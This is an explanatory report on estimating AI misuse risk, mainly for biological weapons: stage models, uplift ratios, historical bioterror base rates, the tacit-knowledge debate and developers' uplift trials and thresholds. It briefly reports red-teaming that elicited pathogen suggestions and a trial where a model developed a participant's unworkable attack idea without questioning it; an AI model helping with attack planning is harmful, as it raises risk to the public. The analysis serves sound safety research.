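# From dangerous AI capability to actual harm: separating the stages in misuse risk assessment

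## The stages between what a model can do and harm in the world

Misuse risk assessment means estimating how much harm people might deliberately do with an AI system. Much of it starts from dangerous-capability tests, in which developers or outside evaluators check whether a model can, for example, answer expert questions about weapons, find flaws in software or write messages that change people's minds. A test score alone isn't enough to estimate how much more harm to expect from a model that passes. For harm to occur, someone has to want to do it and get hold of the model, the model's help has to be worth having, the attack has to work, and the defences against it have to fail.

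Companies already make decisions with only a partial understanding of how a model's capabilities could lead to harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those test results were a reasonable ground for caution, but they did not estimate how much harm the models would cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticize developers' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of the risk, without measuring the risk itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes inferring real-world risk from laboratory results as persistently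 difficult, and asks evaluators to write down the assumptions they use to do it.

### Terms

A capability is something a model can do under test conditions. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define it as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that people do five times as well. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. A zero in a small comparison group can also be due to chance, though.

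Ratios are easy to compare across tasks, but they don't show the starting success rate. Suppose one model raises a success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and another raises it from 10% to 50%. Both ratios are 5. Over 1,000 attempts, the first model adds 4 successes and the second adds 400.

A base rate is how often an event, such as a successful attack, happens before the model's effect is counted. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step check for marginal risk, mainly for models that anyone can download. The assessor names the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, gives evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked seven published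 misuse analyses and found six incomplete. They said these six were insufficient on their own to show marginal risk, but that this did not make them wrong.

The marginal risk from a model can be large even when the harm existed before it. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before image generators existed, but downloadable models let people with no editing skill make such images of a specific person. Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk considerable.

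An assessor needs a threat model, an explicit account of who would cause the harm, through what stages, to whom and how badly. A stage is an event that must happen before harm can occur. A bottleneck stage stops most attempts, so making it easier raises the risk most. Developers also use these terms, sometimes loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' policies, quotes one developer's promise to map combinations of actors, attack pathways, capability bottlenecks and types of harm. The reviewers gave that framework 25% for how precisely it defines its method, partly because the developer does not explain how it will find the bottlenecks.

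### A generic chain

Most accounts of misuse, whatever the field, fit a chain of six stages:

1. Intent: someone decides to cause harm and makes an attempt.
2. Access: that person gets the use of a sufficiently capable model, despite any safeguards.
3. Useful help: the model supplies something the person could not have got as easily elsewhere, and the person manages to use it.
4. Technical success: the product works as the attacker meant it to.
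5. Getting past defences: filters, guards, software updates, health systems or plain suspicion fail to stop it.
6. Damage: people lose money, health, lives or something else of value, in some amount.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models, mostly measures one part of useful help, which is whether the model can answer correctly. Benchmark scores don't show whether a particular person could act on a correct answer.

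In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) use a shorter version, the Misuse Chain, to work out where governments and companies could intervene. They define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. The chain begins when an actor acquires the capabilities needed for the misuse, not all of which involve AI. For example, an automated propaganda campaign also needs social media accounts that look authentic. In the later journal version, Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) add that worries about AI and biological weapons have motivated efforts to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The misuse then causes harm, for instance when people see the content it produced. A response follows, which can include punishment for the perpetrator and remedies for victims.

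Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* uses faked pornographic images to illustrate interventions at each stage. A developer can block its image generator from producing sexual images, a platform can find the fakes and stop people from sharing them, and courts can punish some of those who make them. Earlier interventions tend to interfere with a larger number of legitimate users. For example, a ban on any text about violence also affects people writing fiction. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and because of it they prefer later interventions where these are enough. Responding after an attack cannot spare its victim, but it can reduce the number of later attacks.

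### Three kinds of evidence

An assessor also needs to know what evidence exists for each stage. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, sort the evidence into plausibility, performance and observed use. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a shorter version for policymakers. CSET explains there that the framework covers how likely a misuse is, and that its severity is a subject for other research.

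Plausibility tests check whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, even once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers act as hostile users. A success is limited evidence, and a failure is weaker still, because a better prompt, extra tools or more retries might have brought the ability out. Researchers call this work elicitation, and nobody has a reliable way to know when they have done enough of it. Red-teaming also tends to stop early. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that the exercises end once harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search.

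Goldstein and Sastry give an example of such a result. In 2023, MIT students got a chatbot to offer suggestions about pandemic pathogens. The paper describing the exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, though it had not tested whether the chatbot did better than Google. Later studies that made a comparison had less clear results.

Performance tests measure how reliably and cheaply a system does a task, and whether it beats the alternatives. They include benchmarks and uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who do not. Some experiments also test later stages. Kreps and Kriner, in a study that Goldstein and Sastry describe, sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, to see whether a bad actor could fake the opinions of constituents. Legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few percent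 less often. The experiment showed that such letters could pass as real ones with actual legislators, which a benchmark could not have established, but it could not show whether anyone was running such a campaign.

Assessors need evidence of observed use, meaning what people have actually done with a model. This evidence comes from companies monitoring their own services, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking what the use was, who was behind it and how often it happened. The record is always partial, since people who misuse a system try to hide it, but assessors can still use it to correct a wrong threat model. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid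 detection.

Plausibility and performance tests mostly inform two of the six stages, useful help and technical success. Observed use matters most for assessing intent, because no laboratory can recruit real attackers. Both the tests and observed use address defences to some extent, but neither does so thoroughly.

### From stages to a number

The practice of breaking a disaster into stages comes from engineering, above all from nuclear reactor safety. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 laid out accident scenarios as trees of events and estimated their frequencies. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, then defined a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry for *Probabilistic risk analysis* still defines risk with almost the same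 three questions. Kaplan and Garrick also separated a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the danger turns into damage. A dangerous capability is a hazard in this sense, as is the ocean, which is far riskier to cross in a rowboat than in a liner.

For misuse, the calculation usually takes this form:

*expected harm = attempts × probability of passing each stage, given the earlier ones × damage per success*

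Murray and colleagues use a version of it for cyberattacks, and other researchers have used similar reasoning to estimate deaths from biological attacks. As a generic example, suppose people make 100 attempts a year, and each attempt has to pass three stages with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Then a new model makes some of the stages easier.

| What the model changes | Calculation | Successes a year |
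|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 4 |
| Raises 0.8 to 1 | 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 | 5 |
| Doubles 0.1 to 0.2 | 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 8 |
| Does both | 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 | 10 |

A test report on the 0.8 stage would look alarming because the model makes success certain, but the effect is one extra success a year. A report on the 0.1 stage would show that people with the model still fail four times out of five, yet the number of successful attacks has doubled. This is because improving a stage that people already pass with probability 0.8 can multiply the total by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, while improving the bottleneck, the stage at 0.1, could in principle multiply it by ten. For the same reason, Murray and colleagues save their experts' time in their cyber work by not estimating uplift for steps whose success rate is already above 85%.

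In the last row, the two improvements together add 6 successes, although separately they add 1 and 4. An evaluator who tests skills one at a time and adds up the results will underestimate their combined effect.

The frequency of successful attacks also depends on the base rate of attempts. With one attempt every ten years instead of 100 a year, the same three stages give a success about once in 250 years, and doubling the probability of passing the bottleneck stage makes it once in 125. Whether that is worrying depends on the damage. Kaplan and Garrick disliked defining risk as probability times consequence, because this treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as equal when their products are the same. They preferred to say "probability and consequence" and to show a whole curve. The product is still useful for comparing a world with a model to a world without it, as long as the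 assessor also reports the likelihood and the damage separately.

### Where the product misleads

Attackers differ in skill, money and patience, so a person who gets through one stage is more likely than average to get through the next. Suppose 100 people attempt a task with two stages. Half are skilled and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and pass each stage 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50% at each stage, and multiplying the two averages gives 25 expected successes. The correct figure is 41, because about 45 of the 50 people who reach the second stage are skilled.

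If a model brings the unskilled group level with the skilled group at the first stage only, the pass rate there rises from 50% to 90%. Successes rise only from 41 to 45, because most of the additional people who pass the first stage fail at the second. The formula includes the words "given the earlier ones" because each probability has to describe the people who actually reach that stage. An experiment that tests a single stage on a fresh group of volunteers does not measure that probability. Murray and colleagues suggest including attacker skill explicitly in the calculation, as a common cause of success at several stages.

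Attackers can also switch routes. If they can try several independent routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all of them fail, so two routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance of success. If they have to commit to one, they will presumably take the best. In that case, suppose the usual route works 30% of the time and a model raises a poor alternative from 5% to 30%. A trial of the alternative would measure a sixfold uplift, but the attacker would be no better off. A trial can just as easily understate a model's effect, because a model that is useless on the tested route may help a good deal on a route nobody tested. A defence that closes one route may also mostly send attackers down another.

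Harm also depends on the number of attempts, which the worked example held at 100. A model that makes an attack look cheap or easy may lead more people to try it, and those already trying may do so more often. Going from 100 attempts to 200 doubles the successes from 4 to 8 even if the success rate at each stage stays the same, so a test of success rates would miss this increase. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each one makes. They concede that their model doesn't account for the fact that more people will probably try once success becomes more likely. Defenders also adapt, which works against these increases, and Kapoor and colleagues ask assessors to allow for it.

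Evidence on actual harm from AI is limited in most fields, so these estimates are hard to check. Murray and colleagues consider biological weapons a partial exception because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk.

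## Past biological attacks as a base rate

An upper limit estimated from the lack of attacks is only as reliable as the historical record, which is thin for biology. Terrorists and criminals have seldom used biological agents, and most of those who tried hurt nobody. Most discussion focuses on two cases. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent heavily on biological weapons in the early 1990s but failed. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died.

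### What the databases count

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. *Going Viral* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, 2022) reports that 38 of them, or 0.02%, were biological. *Bioterrorism* (Tin and colleagues, 2022) uses the same database and years but counts 33 biological events, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries.

The Global Terrorism Database covers only attacks and attempted attacks, but other databases use wider definitions. POICN, a database of incidents involving unconventional weapons, also includes plots and attempts to get an agent, and it held 107 biological incidents at its last update in 2017. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) uses a still wider definition that includes threats and hoaxes. It lists 55 terrorist and 66 criminal events involving biological agents between 1960 and 1999. Eight of the criminal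 attacks caused casualties, with 29 deaths in all. The only terrorist attack that caused casualties was in 1984, when the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant food in Oregon and 751 people fell ill, but none died.

That one attack probably accounts for about 93% of the injuries that Tin and colleagues found, and the 2001 letters probably account for five of the nine deaths. An average over the whole record therefore mostly reflects these two events.

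The counts are also incomplete. Tucker's database includes only incidents that the police or the press learned of, and 22 of the 55 terrorist cases lacked information that the analysis needed. Failed attacks are especially easy to miss. Tin and colleagues list only one event in Japan, although Tucker attributes ten failed biological attacks there to Aum Shinrikyo. An assessor needs those missing cases to estimate how often attempts fail.

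### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 (Bleek, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult's biological attacks appear to have harmed no one, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

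Part of Aum Shinrikyo's trouble was organizational. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult, and *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reports their conclusions. The cult's leaders did the key work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with useful skills. The hierarchy also gave control to some people who were poorly equipped to judge technical questions.

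The cult also lacked skill. Bleek notes that the programme's head had no practical understanding of the kind of organism the cult was working with, and thinks the cult most likely never had harmful material. Its delivery methods were so crude that even harmful material would probably have sickened few people.

Police largely failed to detect the cult's weapons work. They took samples after neighbours complained of a smell, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. But the cult dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 because it expected a raid after police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud.

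Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that several of these problems would each have been enough to cause it. This makes it hard to say what a helpful AI model would have changed. Even with a large uplift at one stage, the cult would probably have failed at another.

The cult also kept trying. Its chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it, and its chemical attack on the subway killed at least 12 people and injured thousands. Danzig and colleagues therefore treat a group's failures more as a warning than as a reassurance. According to Bleek, the cult's leader instead concluded that American talk of bioterrorism was a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

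### The 2001 letters

The anthrax letters killed five people and sickened 17 others, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*. Investigators concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence researcher, sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) also covers how investigators ruled out an earlier suspect, another scientist.

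If the investigators were right, the attacker had no organization or large budget, but he had professional training and a job that gave him legitimate access to a laboratory, so he had passed the skill and materials stages before he formed any plan. He used the mail for delivery. He went undetected for almost seven years, despite one of the largest investigations in American history. The death toll is a poor measure of the attack's success because part of the aim was to frighten people, as Ackerman and colleagues point out.

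The letters are weak evidence about uplift from AI models, since an expert insider needs a chatbot's help least. They do show that funding is a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is. But the two cases differ in organization, skill, access, delivery and purpose, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

### No past events, and which events to count

Righetti studies a narrower threat, an epidemic started by a "lone wolf", defined as up to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organization or a state. An epidemic here means a disease that spreads between people and causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. No past attack meets both definitions. Of the two best-known cases, Aum doesn't qualify because too many members worked on its weapons, and the letters don't because they caused no epidemic.

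A count of zero is compatible with quite different risks. If the chance of such an epidemic were 1% a year, 50 years would pass without one about 60% of the time. At 0.1% a year, this would happen 95% of the time. Fifty years without an epidemic are therefore only weak evidence about which of these two risks is correct, even though they differ tenfold. They are strong evidence only against rates above about 6% a year, which would leave less than a 5% chance of seeing no epidemics. An assessor who thinks only the last 20 years are comparable, because the relevant biology was too difficult before that, has strong evidence only against rates above about 14%.

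The difference matters because the damage could be so large. A 1% annual chance of an event that kills a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, while the attacks that Tin and colleagues counted killed nine people in 50 years.

A reference class is the set of past events that an assessor treats as similar to the one in question. Each row below is a defensible reference class.

| Reference class | Events |
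|---|---|
| Biological attacks and attempted attacks, 1970–2019 (Ackerman and colleagues) | 38 |
| Biological incidents up to 2017, including plots and attempts to acquire agents (POICN) | 107 |
| Terrorist and criminal events, 1960–1999, including hoaxes (Tucker) | 121 |
| Known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons (Bleek) | 2 |
| Epidemics started by lone wolves (Righetti) | 0 |

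The success rate also depends heavily on what is counted. The fourth row counts two efforts, Aum's and the 2001 letters, and only the letters killed anyone, so the rate is one in two. Counting each attack separately gives ten failures in ten attempts for Aum alone.

Past frequency is also a guide to the future only if whatever kept it low stays in place. Righetti gives the most common explanation for the lack of epidemic terrorism: it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a strong version of this view, in which many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. On that view, a model that removed the difficulty would also increase the number of attempts, and the past rate would be far too low an estimate of future attacks.

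Ackerman and colleagues put more weight on motive. A contagious weapon would probably hit a group's own supporters, so most groups with limited aims have reason to avoid it, and apocalyptic cults are the main exception. The number of past attacks is consistent with either a lack of motive or a lack of technical ability, but better technical help would change less if the explanation is a lack of motive.

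### A few capable actors or many weak ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a model instead of a count of past attacks. In the model, an actor has to pass N steps to get from intent to a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's "power" along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. The model then gives the likely perpetrator if an event occurs.

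In a simplified example with invented numbers, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at every step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

With five steps, the strong actors account for 98% of successes, although the weak actors outnumber them a thousand to one. With three steps, the weak actors account for most successes. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern, in which the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor but weaker actors can quickly overtake as the number of steps falls. An AI model that doubled the weak actors' chance of success at all five steps would raise their successes from 0.1 to 3.2, while doubling it at one step would raise them only to 0.2.

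When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does the most to limit how many actors can succeed. Montague (2023) describes Sandberg and Nelson's paper as placing most of the danger with biohackers and disgruntled students as a group, which fits the model's short chains of steps better than its long ones. He adds that Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged that a single, much harder step might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat.

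The model handles these two cases poorly because it reduces an actor to one number. Aum had a large budget but was weak in the skills it needed, while the suspect in the letters case had strong skills but a small budget. Lone actors also look stronger in the data than one might expect. In POICN, 31% of the incidents in which a lone actor pursued a biological weapon ended in an attack, against 19% for formal organizations. Ackerman and colleagues add that the lone actors' attacks tended to be less sophisticated, which in Sandberg and Nelson's terms may mean that they faced a shorter chain.

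### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many biosecurity researchers think the hardest step is acquiring tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in words. If they are right, a chatbot that answers every written question correctly removes only a little of the difficulty.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes this case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Soviet institute designed a biological weapon and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, which needed five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI-written instructions have the same limits, and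 that a novice could not tell when they were wrong. She also counts a team's shared knowledge and an organization's working habits as tacit knowledge, which secrecy tends to damage. Aum fits this account well, as does Richard Danzig's remark in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that biology takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

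Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, agree that ignoring tacit knowledge distorts perceptions of the threat. But they find that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of the barrier created by the need for tacit knowledge, so they do not treat it as permanent.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper from the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey reply that relying on this barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 without scientific training by using information from the internet and solving problems as they came up. They also asked three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory task with a virus and judged the guidance accurate.

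Neither piece of evidence quite addresses the point in dispute. Accurate guidance does not show that a novice could carry it out, and *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, treats performance at the bench as the real question. Breivik's bomb was chemistry, not biology. Brent and McKelvey maintain that his work was more complex than the relevant biology, but Aum succeeded with chemistry and failed with biology, which is a reason to doubt that skill in chemistry carries over.

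Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) arranges laboratory skills by how long they take to learn, from basic manual techniques, which take days or weeks, to diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. It recommends that assessors ask which skills a harmful outcome depends on, and notes that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Most of those graduates presumably had teachers and no need for secrecy, so the figure is better evidence of how learnable the skills are than of how someone would fare alone and in secret.

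The disagreement is partly about definitions. Brent and McKelvey say knowledge stops being tacit once someone can put it into words, and they think models can supply much of it. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that definition is too narrow. The two sides are also discussing different tasks. Jia and colleagues discuss laboratory protocols, while Ouagrham-Gormley is concerned with a whole weapons programme, in which people have to fit many stages together.

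Aum's failure cannot show whether written instructions are enough, because it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. Better benchmarks of models' written answers, which Brent and McKelvey call for, cannot settle this either, since both sides could accept that the answers are correct and still disagree about whether they are enough. Trials in which novices do harmless laboratory work, with and without a model, for long enough to learn would provide more useful evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports such a trial, which found no gain on its main measure, though few people in either group succeeded.

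If Jia and colleagues are right, unsupervised beginners should become competent at basic techniques within weeks, whereas Ouagrham-Gormley's view implies that they should stall when a protocol needs adapting or when one stage has to feed into the next, even with a good model to consult. A direct test would be to give several laboratories the same unfamiliar but harmless protocol, then provide some with an AI model and others with a visit from the people who wrote it. Ouagrham-Gormley proposes observing working scientists who use AI tools and recording where they get stuck and how they get past it.

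## Trials that score written attack plans, and the thresholds they inform

The dispute over tacit knowledge is about what people can do in a laboratory, but developers have relied heavily on trials that test only written work. Participants, some with access to a model and some without, write a plan for a biological attack or a protocol for one difficult part of it, and experts grade the results. These trials cover more than a benchmark does, because participants have to work out what to ask the model and which answers to use. They measure whether the model gives useful help, and they let graders make an educated guess about whether the plans would work technically.

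### The 2024 studies

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 36 people, including experts, students and novices, plan a fictional attack in teams of three. Some teams used only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts then judged how viable the plans were. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The novices' plans had major flaws even when they used a chatbot.

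The teams used the chatbots' public versions, which sometimes refused to answer. The result therefore reflects the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge, and is weak evidence of what someone could do with a model that never refuses.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was larger, with 50 experts who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and graders marked the answers out of ten. The model raised the experts' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. OpenAI did not find these gains statistically significant.

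The experts seem to have gained more from the model, but OpenAI gave them a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version. The difference could come from expertise, refusals or chance.

Both studies were small and tested models that are now far out of date. RAND had only about a dozen plans to compare, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

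### Anthropic's trial with novices

Anthropic removed the safeguards from its Claude models for its own trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, describes one of these trials. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute lists no such trial for the other six developers. It left out OpenAI's 2024 study, presumably because that study tested an older model.

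In the trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, the control group scored about 25% and people with the model scored 2.53 times as much, or about 63%. Anthropic had set a fivefold gain as the threshold for significant additional risk. The research organization Epoch AI found this confusing, since five times 25% is 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold.

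Although 2.53 was well below five, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Opus 4. It later described this as a precaution, taken because its models had improved so much on its tests that it could no longer confidently rule out that they would help people with basic scientific or technical training develop such weapons. In results Anthropic published two months before the release, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

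### Trials with experts

For its next trials, Anthropic recruited biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence, and asked them to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. In the late 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a larger trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document it published about the model's abilities and risks. The trial produced 33 protocols. Biologists wrote 28 of them, six with only the internet, ten with Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview wrote the other five alone. The biologists with Mythos Preview earned an average of 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference.

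The ratio of those scores is about 1.7, lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5. But people with Mythos Preview made fewer serious mistakes than people with Opus 4.5. Each ratio depends on its own small control group, so the lower ratio is not evidence that the newer model helped less.

### Counting fatal mistakes

The graders also checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. A protocol that avoided 17 of the 18 could still get a high average score, even though it would produce nothing.

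The table shows the average number of critical failures in each group. The last column is illustrative and assumes that everyone in a group was equally likely to fail each check and that failing one check did not affect the others.

| Group | People | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Checks passed | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 63% | 0.027% |
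| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 69% | 0.12% |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 76% | 0.73% |
| Anthropic's mark for a notable result | – | 1.8 | 90% | 15% |

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the share of checks passed rises by a fifth, but the chance of producing a protocol with no critical failures rises about 27-fold. This is the main reason to prefer a count of critical errors to an average score. Models can improve steadily for years without producing a usable plan, and then a little more improvement can make usable plans common.

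The illustration probably overstates how close Mythos Preview was to that point. The best protocol had two critical failures, all but two of the protocols had at least four, and the five that the model wrote alone each had three to five. These similar counts may mean that nearly all the protocols failed the same few checks. If so, the chance of a flawless protocol would stay near zero until a model solved those problems. Failure rates for each check would show whether this was the case, but publishing them would also show attackers which parts are hard.

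The groups are also small. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, which could be due to chance or to different conditions. Everyone had 16 hours to work, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the others over three.

Counting critical errors also gives every fatal mistake the same weight. Some are easy to notice and fix after a first failed attempt, while others take years of training to diagnose. Real attackers, unlike participants in a written trial, may be able to try again, as Aum Shinrikyo did for years. A plan with one fatal but obvious mistake may therefore be nearly as useful to them as a perfect one. However, Anthropic notes that a significant gap would remain between a flawless protocol and a successful result, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

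### Plans for whole attacks

Anthropic tested broader planning separately. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they thought the results were similar to those of earlier models. In some cases, the model developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

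In June 2026, Anthropic ran a similar trial with Claude Mythos 5 and five teams of three. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Self-reported uplift is also weak evidence. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in areas unfamiliar to the user, but one warned that people may be worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

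Anthropic found stronger signs of uplift in an exercise with a harmless goal. It paired biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked them to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists on both scientific quality and feasibility. In 16 hours, the teams did work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that access to the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure the specialists' advantage without it.

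Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes results from another planning exercise with two scientific scenarios. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both findings can be right, because the model may let people write a report in 16 hours that they could not otherwise have written, but that describes a plan that still would not work.

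### From a score to a decision

Developers use these results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

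OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for help with known weapons. The table uses OpenAI's wording from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Developer | Who gets help | What the help leads to | Stages the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Intent, access, and the damage that follows |
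| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Intent, access, getting past defences, and damage |
| Google DeepMind (Uplift level 1) | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, in reference scenarios | None explicitly, but it gives no method for estimating the harm |

A threshold can reasonably leave out access, since it is used to decide how strongly to restrict access. But leaving out intent and damage allows a model to cross a threshold without anyone having estimated the expected harm. Google DeepMind's wording mentions expected harm, so applying it literally would require estimates of how many people will attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, neither of which a plan-scoring trial provides.

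OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, covers models that would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers only the first of these, and only if the model replaces scarce experts. Anthropic narrowed CB-2 in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the change in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says a reasonable main scenario is that expertise stops being a barrier, but he worries about considering only that route.

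The thresholds also depend on the baseline a model is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used those available in 2023 in the Mythos Preview card. An old baseline prevents a developer from treating a dangerous model as harmless just because a competitor has released a similar one. But uplift over a 2023 baseline doesn't measure the marginal risk of releasing one more model today.

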